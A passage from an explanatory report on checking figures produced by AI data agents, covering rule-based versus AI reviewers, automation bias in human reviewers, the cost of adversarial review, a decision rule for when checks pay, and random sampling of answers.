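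Rules can also test some aspects of meaning if the company has written down its definitions. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a data agent that checks each result against the metric's definition before it answers. A program tests whether the query applied the required filters and period, whether it returned any data and whether the values are possible. The program can also detect that "revenue" is ambiguous, because the company's list of metrics contains two kinds of revenue, whereas a model might pick one.

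### When the rules are wrong

Fixed code also makes mistakes, particularly when it has to interpret ordinary language. Meyer and colleagues compared a code verifier with AI models on 744 checks of their simulated billing calls. A typical check was whether the agent had quoted the right payment. The agent might say "sixty-five fifty-two" or "sixty-five dollars and fifty-two cents", and the verifier had to recognise the amount and what it referred to.

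One model agreed with the code on 99.1% of the checks and another on 98.9%. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, the model was right in 7 cases and the code in 8. All the code's errors came from misreading speech. For example, it might read a postcode as a quantity or mistake a number of payments for a number of months. The models' errors included overlooked evidence and inconsistent verdicts.

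The review covered only cases where the two methods disagreed, so it could not find cases where both made the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat the 99.1% as a measure of consistency between two fallible methods, not accuracy.

A database check usually reads numbers from fixed fields, which avoids the problems of speech. It still has trouble with free text, such as a notes column where a German employee would read "1.200" as one thousand two hundred and a British employee would read it as 1.2. The code's mistakes are easier to reproduce, though. Once a programmer corrects a faulty rule, the team can run the new version on every earlier case to see what else the old one got wrong.

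### How often people check

The person who receives a number often doesn't check it, so a company can't rely on that person to catch what the maker and checker missed. In 60 ChatGPT sessions, Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data or the calculation. Eight of the 20 participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT's output, but people mostly reacted only when a chart looked wrong. Their confidence in the results averaged 3.7 out of 5, although 26 of the sessions contained a flawed chart, a false conclusion or both.

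More experienced users report better habits. In September 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 129 people taking its courses, most of whom used AI daily. In the interviews, 51% described checking Claude's work against something external, such as source documents, their own data or another person. The participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, whereas Lee and colleagues read users' actual conversations, so the difference between the two groups may be smaller than it appears.

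Lack of expertise was the most common obstacle in Anthropic's interviews, ahead of time pressure. Participants felt less able to judge whether an answer was complete (3.5 out of 5) than whether it was correct (3.7), which fits the evidence that omissions are hard to spot. Eighteen people described an error they had missed, and half had since changed how they work. Some now approve each step of a long task instead of reviewing only the result.

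A willing reviewer also needs to see the evidence. In the billing calls, the simulated AI caller considered its requests fulfilled in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 (54%) of these failed verification. The caller could hear the agent say that a payment had gone through but could not check the account. A manager who receives only a finished slide is in a similar position. The slide's appearance is a poor guide to whether its numbers were tested, since the most polished of the three outputs in Koren's comparison was the only one with no numerical test.

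### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The closest evidence on reported numbers comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,784 people saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a value above it, supposedly from an AI, for a particular year and category of emissions, and participants had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers planted the errors by hand, basing them on real mistakes by language models.

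| Error in the suggested value | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Typing error | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Value that broke the definition | 31% |

The definition at the bottom of every screen required, for instance, that a value cover the whole company, but more than two-thirds of participants accepted values that broke the rules. Subject expertise also matters when judging correct values. One correct value looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two standard ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

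A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions, which might have made people more wary. Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate. When people had to correct each suggestion they rejected, they accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer right ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A company that makes its approvers replace every number they reject will probably see fewer rejections.

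These participants were paid online workers, not analysts, and each type of error appeared in only a few tables. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment measures what reviewers miss but not how much of that comes from seeing the AI's answer.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that comes closer to isolating the influence of a wrong answer. In it, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

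Reviewers can still miss errors when they look at the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that 64% opened both source documents for every claim. Participants still followed the AI's advice in about 36% of the cases where it was wrong. Some might have reached the same wrong verdict on their own, so 36% is an upper limit on how often the wrong advice changed their verdict.

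The order in which people see information also affects their judgment. *First Impressions* (2026) showed participants an AI summary and user reviews of a product. The summary moved their ratings more when it came before the reviews than when it came after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Product ratings have no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the summary caused errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation.

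Seeing the evidence before an AI's answer does not seem to teach people to check better later. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults practised judging health claims. About eight days later, those who had seen the evidence first did no better without AI than those who had seen the answer first. But the AI's answers were all correct, so the study did not test whether people would have resisted a wrong one.

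Someone who has to approve a number, such as an employee signing off a figure for Anthropic's leadership, can guard against these errors by writing down what the number should measure and roughly how large it should be before opening the maker's report. A manager who has written "what we keep per order, after refunds" has a good chance of noticing that the verified $50 is an average before refunds.

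## What a check costs and when it is worth it

A second review takes time and money for every number, including those that were already right. The most direct measurement of this cost for business data comes from Anthropic's data team.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic tests a change to its agent by altering one part and comparing the results on a fixed set of questions with known answers. In June 2026 it reported that adversarial review raised accuracy on this set by 6%. With the review, the agent also used 32% more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and took 72% longer to answer.

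The post does not say whether 6% means percentage points or a relative increase, and it gives neither the accuracy before the change nor the number of questions. If accuracy with review was 95%, the company's overall figure, then accuracy without review was 89% if the 6% means percentage points and 89.6% if it means a relative increase. Either way, review removed slightly more than half of the wrong answers. If accuracy started much lower, review removed a smaller share of them.

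The team also tried a cheaper model as the reviewer to shorten the wait, but it lost most of the accuracy gain and was hardly any faster. The team's template still requires a review of every query, and a person must also sign off on figures for leadership. Each answer ends with a footer that records the reviewer's approval and the number of review rounds.

Better instructions made a much larger difference. The team writes "skills", files that tell the agent which definitions and tables to use and how to carry out an analysis. Claude never answered more than 21% of the test questions correctly without these files, but consistently exceeded 95% with them and regularly reached about 99% in some domains. Some of that gain may come from adversarial review, because one of the skills tells the agent to run it, but review probably accounts for only a small part of the 74-point rise. A team without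 agreed definitions for its metrics should write those before adding a reviewer, which would otherwise have nothing reliable to check against.

Good reference material can also save time. In an example from Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's agent answered a question in 1 minute 22 seconds with its memory of earlier corrections. Without that memory, it was still working on the same question after 22 minutes.

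*Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes how Anthropic employees use the agent in Slack, a workplace chat program. In one channel, it answered more than 75% of the questions people posted over a month, typically within a minute or two. The post doesn't mention adversarial review, so those times may not include it. If they don't, a review that adds 72% to the response time would turn a 90-second wait into about two and a half minutes.

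A drawback of quick answers in Slack is that they may contain only one or two figures, without the trend that a dashboard reader can use for comparison. Peng and Zhao warn that people who don't follow the data regularly are likely to accept a confidently wrong answer. Their safeguards add little or no waiting time. The agent can read only tables and metrics that the data team has approved, and any open warning about data quality appears below the answer. The team also tracks, for each domain, how often users correct an answer or give it a thumbs-down.

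### What other data agents cost

Reports from other companies do not give a separate cost for a reviewer, but they show how cheap an ordinary answer has become.

*A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compares a chain of five specialised agents at Rakuten, an online retailer, with a single agent that used the same model. None of the five agents tried to refute the answer. The chain cost about five cents more per question and was far more accurate, but 40 of the 300 tests were security tests, such as commands to delete data. Without those tests the gap is smaller, with the chain at 94.6% and the single agent at 75.8%. Removing the agents that interpret results, write the report or design charts left accuracy unchanged, so the gain in accuracy presumably came from the agent that retrieves the data, and the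 others mainly improved the presentation.

Pinecone, a database company, reports that answering one of its own data questions cost $0.35 with a general coding agent, $0.20 with its first purpose-built agent and $0.07 with the current one. Both purpose-built agents got 68.3% right on a set of 101 questions weighted towards hard ones. Pinecone's account also promotes the product behind the current agent.

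*DataWeave* (2026) reports similar accuracy at even lower cost. *Insight Agents* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon agent for sellers that ran on a 2024 model, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost per question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and colleagues, five agents | 95.3% | $0.08 | 23.8 s (mean) |
| Manoj and colleagues, one agent | 72.7% | $0.03 | 15.2 s (mean) |
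| Pinecone, current version | 68.3% | $0.07 | Not given |
| *DataWeave*, with document search | 72.8% | $0.0065 | 18.0 s (median) |
| Bai and colleagues | 89.5% | Not given | 13.6 s (90th percentile) |

The accuracy figures are not comparable because each team wrote its own questions. Costs depend on the task. *BatchDAG* (2026), which describes an agent for sales data, puts the cost at $0.02 for a question that needs only database queries and estimates just under $4 for one that requires reading a whole collection of meeting transcripts.

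If a reviewer adds about a third to the bill, as Anthropic's did, it would cost two or three cents per question at Rakuten or Pinecone. A blind recomputation would cost roughly as much as the first answer. Having a person investigate a flag is far more expensive, since 15 minutes of work at $60 an hour costs $15.

When Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers, AI models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based programs, and giving a model tools multiplied its cost by another 2.2 to 4.4. They concluded that AI checking is worth its cost only in a narrow range of cases, mainly where errors are common or a person screens the citations it flags.

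### A rule for deciding

A team can compare the expected cost of a number with and without a check. Let *p* be the base rate (*b* in the earlier formulas), *d* the share of wrong numbers that the checker catches (1 − *m* in the earlier formulas) and *f* the false-alarm rate, as before. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong number, *C* the cost of the check and *T* the cost of handling a flag.

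Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the team pays *C* every time and *T* for every flag, and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on the errors that get through. The checker flags a share *pd* of the numbers correctly and (1 − *p*)*f* wrongly. The check therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *T*.

Suppose 5% of the numbers are wrong, and the checker catches 90% of the wrong ones but also rejects 10% of the right ones, so it flags 14% of all the numbers. If each check costs $0.50 and each flag costs $15, the right-hand side is $0.50 + 0.14 × $15 = $2.60. Dividing by *pd*, which is 0.045, gives about $58, so the check is worth its cost when *L* is above that amount.

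For a lookup where a mistake would cost $20, the check prevents an average loss of $0.90 and costs $2.60, so it isn't worth doing. If a mistake would cost $50,000, the check prevents an average loss of $2,250 for the same $2.60.

The expected loss from a wrong number, *L*, can be smaller than the amount being spent. If a wrong number would change a $50,000 decision only one time in five, and would then waste half the money, *L* is $5,000, which still clearly justifies the cost of the check.

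Most of the $2.60 goes on handling flags, so a cheaper checker may save little. The threshold changes as follows when one part of the example changes:

| Change to the example | Check pays when *L* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | $58 |
| The check is free | $47 |
| The checker rejects 2% of right numbers instead of 10% | $32 |
| The checker costs half as much but catches only 30% of errors | $127 |
| Only 1% of numbers are wrong before the check | $236 |

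The base rate of errors can vary greatly within one company. In tests by Manoj and colleagues, the five-agent chain failed 1 of 65 simple totals and 4 of 30 complex analyses. At those rates, the checker from the example would pay for itself if an error cost more than about $158 in a simple total or $30 in a complex analysis. The counts are small, but one would expect complex analyses to fail more often.

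The rule assumes that whoever handles a flag always finds the right answer, and that nobody would have noticed the error without the check. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the audience. Anthropic suggests that a team can tolerate more errors if its readers are data scientists who recognise a wrong answer. If readers would notice a third of the errors in time, *L* falls by a third.

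### Delay, reversibility and reuse

*C* should include the cost of waiting. If a manager whose time is worth $60 an hour waits one more minute for a reviewed answer, *C* rises by $1 and the threshold goes from $58 to $80. The delay seems small compared with the two to four hours per query that OpenAI's data agent saves, by its team's estimate as reported by VentureBeat. Delay matters more when losses grow every minute. An agent that finds a fault in a shop's payment page should report it at once, and the checker can test the finding while engineers respond.

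*L* depends partly on how easily a decision can be undone. If a wrong sales figure leads a shop to rearrange its home page, the shop can undo the change the next day and the loss is one day's sales. If the same figure leads the shop to sign a two-year warehouse lease, the loss may be most of the rent. When a decision is easy to undo, the agent can give a provisional answer immediately and correct it if the check finds an error.

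Reuse also raises *L*, because one check protects every later use of a number. A figure that feeds five separate decisions, each with $20 at stake, has an *L* of $100 and passes the threshold. Reuse is common in conversations with data agents. About 49% of the questions Pinecone's agent answered were follow-ups, so the average conversation contained about two questions, and an error in the first answer could carry over to the second. People reuse a metric's definition even more often, so an hour spent checking the definition of "active customer" can protect thousands of answers.

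### Four levels of checking

Few people can put a dollar value on every question they ask. A team can instead sort numbers by their use and assign each group a level of checking:

| Level | Suitable for | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Governed metric or quick lookup | Casual questions and metrics with an approved definition | No reviewer, but the answer gives its source and date |
| Deterministic checks | Any number from a newly written query | Fixed rules test the query and its result |
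| Adversarial check | Numbers that go into a report or support an ordinary decision | An AI reviewer tries to refute the claim |
| Blind recomputation and human sign-off | Financial statements, figures for leadership, decisions that are hard to reverse | A second party derives the number from the raw data, and a named person approves it |

When a question matches a governed metric, Anthropic's agent calls a function that returns the same number as the company's dashboards. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reports Claude Now Handles 95% of Internal Analytics Queries* mentions a common criticism from commentators, who think analytics should always give the same result for the same question. The function only partly answers this criticism, because the model still has to choose the right metric.

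Deterministic checks take so little computing power that a team can run them on everything. In *Institutional knowledge doesn't scale*, the software company incident.io describes a tool that tests each query without running it, checks that its tables are on an approved list and rejects it if it would read too much data. Such rules mainly protect the database. The data agent in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* also checks results against metric definitions. Its rules rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong in one set of questions, as were 8 of 24 in another. The agent used a small model on invented company data, so these error rates may not apply elsewhere.

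Each level should earn its additional cost. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a rule for this from a simplified mathematical model. In the notation used here, moving up a level pays when

extra cost < *L* × *p* × (increase in *d*).

Anand and Singh's version has another factor because their checks can catch only errors inherited from an earlier step, and it leaves out the cost of handling flags. They also show that when a low-cost check becomes unreliable, it is sometimes best not to check at all, because the more robust check costs more than the errors it would prevent. They tested the model almost entirely on simulated data, so the results support the logic of graded checking but provide no real error rates.

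Cheap rules can make the next level of checking less valuable. If they catch half of the wrong numbers and reject no right ones, the share of wrong numbers among those that remain falls from 5% to about 2.6%. The threshold for adding the adversarial check then rises from $58 to $100.

The same reasoning applies to the highest level. In the original example, about 0.6% of the numbers that pass the adversarial check are still wrong. If a blind recomputation by an analyst costs $100 and catches 70% of these errors, it is worth doing once *L*, the cost of a mistake, exceeds about $25,000, ignoring false alarms.

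The intended use of a number is a better guide to the level of checking than the maker's confidence. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* names forecasts, explanations of anomalies, experiment results and executive reports as the high-stakes questions for which consistent answers matter most. Confidence is less reliable. Emma Tang, who leads data infrastructure at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that the company's agent tended to be overconfident about having found the right table and to start the analysis too soon. Making it spend longer comparing tables improved the results. If such an agent decided which numbers to check, it would probably skip some of those that need it most.

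### Checking a random sample

Under a graded scheme, nobody reviews most quick lookups. If nobody reviews any of them, the team can't tell whether 1% or 30% are wrong, and it needs that error rate, *p*, to decide what to check. Checking a random sample solves this, even though each check costs more than it is likely to save.

Financial auditors work much the same way. They typically examine every unusually large transaction and a sample of the rest, then use the errors in the sample to estimate the total error. In monetary-unit sampling, each dollar is equally likely to be selected, so a $5,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be in the sample as a $50 one. Auditors also look for the cause of each error, because a fault in the billing software can affect every invoice, while a typing mistake affects only one.

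Suppose a data team picks 200 of last month's lookups at random, has an analyst recompute them and finds 8 wrong. The estimated base rate of errors, *p*, is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. In the example above, the check would be worth running if an error costs more than $124 at the lower end of that range, or more than $41 at the upper end. A sample of 100 with no errors would still be compatible with a base rate of up to 3%.

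If the team uses an AI checker instead and doesn't investigate its flags, it has to correct for the checker's own mistakes. When the checker flags a share *q* of the sample, the estimate is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If *d* is 90%, *f* is 10% and the checker flags 14% of the numbers in a sample, the implied base rate is 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. A team that samples important numbers more often than others also has to weight each result by one divided by its chance of selection, or the important numbers will count too heavily.

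Automatic systems need random checks for the same reason. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that accepts an answer when a cheap check gives it a high score. If the system never tests the answers it accepts, it can't detect that the cheap check has become too lenient. The paper's method therefore sends a small random share of these answers to a more reliable check and uses the results to adjust the score required for acceptance.

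Regular sampling would also reveal a decline like the one at Anthropic, where accuracy fell from 95% to 65% in a month. A weekly sample of 50 numbers would contain two or three errors at first and about 17 or 18 by the end. With 35% of the numbers wrong, the threshold in the example drops to just under $20, so even the $20 lookup would be worth checking.

The sampling rate can change with the results. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published such a plan for factories. Inspectors examine every item until a fixed number in a row are good, then examine only a fraction, and go back to examining everything when they find a defect. A data team could follow the same plan for each type of question whenever it changes a table or a definition.

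### Checking everything or only some numbers

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed an all-or-none rule for factories. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the rule minimises total cost only under certain conditions. The decision rule above reduces to the same test, *p* > *C*/*L*, if the checker is perfect and flags cost nothing.

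According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming thought that accepting or rejecting whole batches based on a sample wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would receive defective products. His objection also applies to numbers, since checking one number in ten leaves about nine-tenths of the errors in place. A sample is useful for estimating *p*, but it doesn't replace checking the numbers that matter. Unlike identical parts, reported numbers differ greatly in their stakes, so the same rule can require a company to check every figure in its accounts and almost none of its casual lookups.

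Selective checking can work nearly as well as checking everything if a light check reliably separates good answers from bad ones. Kiyani and colleagues' system accepts answers that score high on the light check, rejects those that score low and sends the rest to an intensive check. On small Sudoku puzzles, using the intensive check at every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The selective system solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, 46% fewer, while the light check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the light check's scores were less decisive, and the selective system reached 60% accuracy with 2 intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when it checked everything.

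These were puzzles and mathematics problems. Business numbers may be closer to the difficult case, because cheap checks reveal little about whether a number fits the intended definition. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) similarly argues that the cheapest of several checkers is not right for every answer, and that always using the most reliable one costs the most.

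*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) warns that spending a limited checking budget selectively can fail when the same warning sign means different things for different kinds of task. A very long query might signal trouble when someone asks for last month's sales but be normal in a study of customer retention, so a single cut-off for both would waste checks on the retention study. The paper also points out that the share of checks that find an error is a poor measure of success by itself, because a team could score highly by checking only a few very suspicious numbers and missing most of the errors.

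Checking everything avoids these judgements and covers casual figures that later end up in a board presentation. The main obstacle is the work that flags create. Pinecone's agent answered 191 questions on one day in May 2026. Reviewing them all with the checker from the example would cost about $96 and produce 27 flags. Spending 15 minutes on each flag would take a person almost seven hours and cost another $400.

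Anthropic reduces this work by having its agent respond to the reviewer's findings. If a review costs 5 cents and the agent can deal with a flag for 10 cents, the threshold falls from $58 to about $1.40, and reviewing nearly every query makes sense. The risk is that the agent gives in to a false alarm and replaces a right number with a wrong one. If it does this for a share *x* of the false alarms, review reduces the number of errors only when

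*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *x*.

In the example, *x* must stay below 47%, even if the agent corrects every real error that the reviewer finds. Anthropic's 6% gain is a net figure, so on its test questions the agent corrected more numbers than it made wrong, if it made any wrong. Another team can measure *x* by giving its agent false objections to numbers that the team knows are right. If the agent usually defends those numbers successfully, the team can let AI review every query and have people check only disputed flags and high-stakes numbers.
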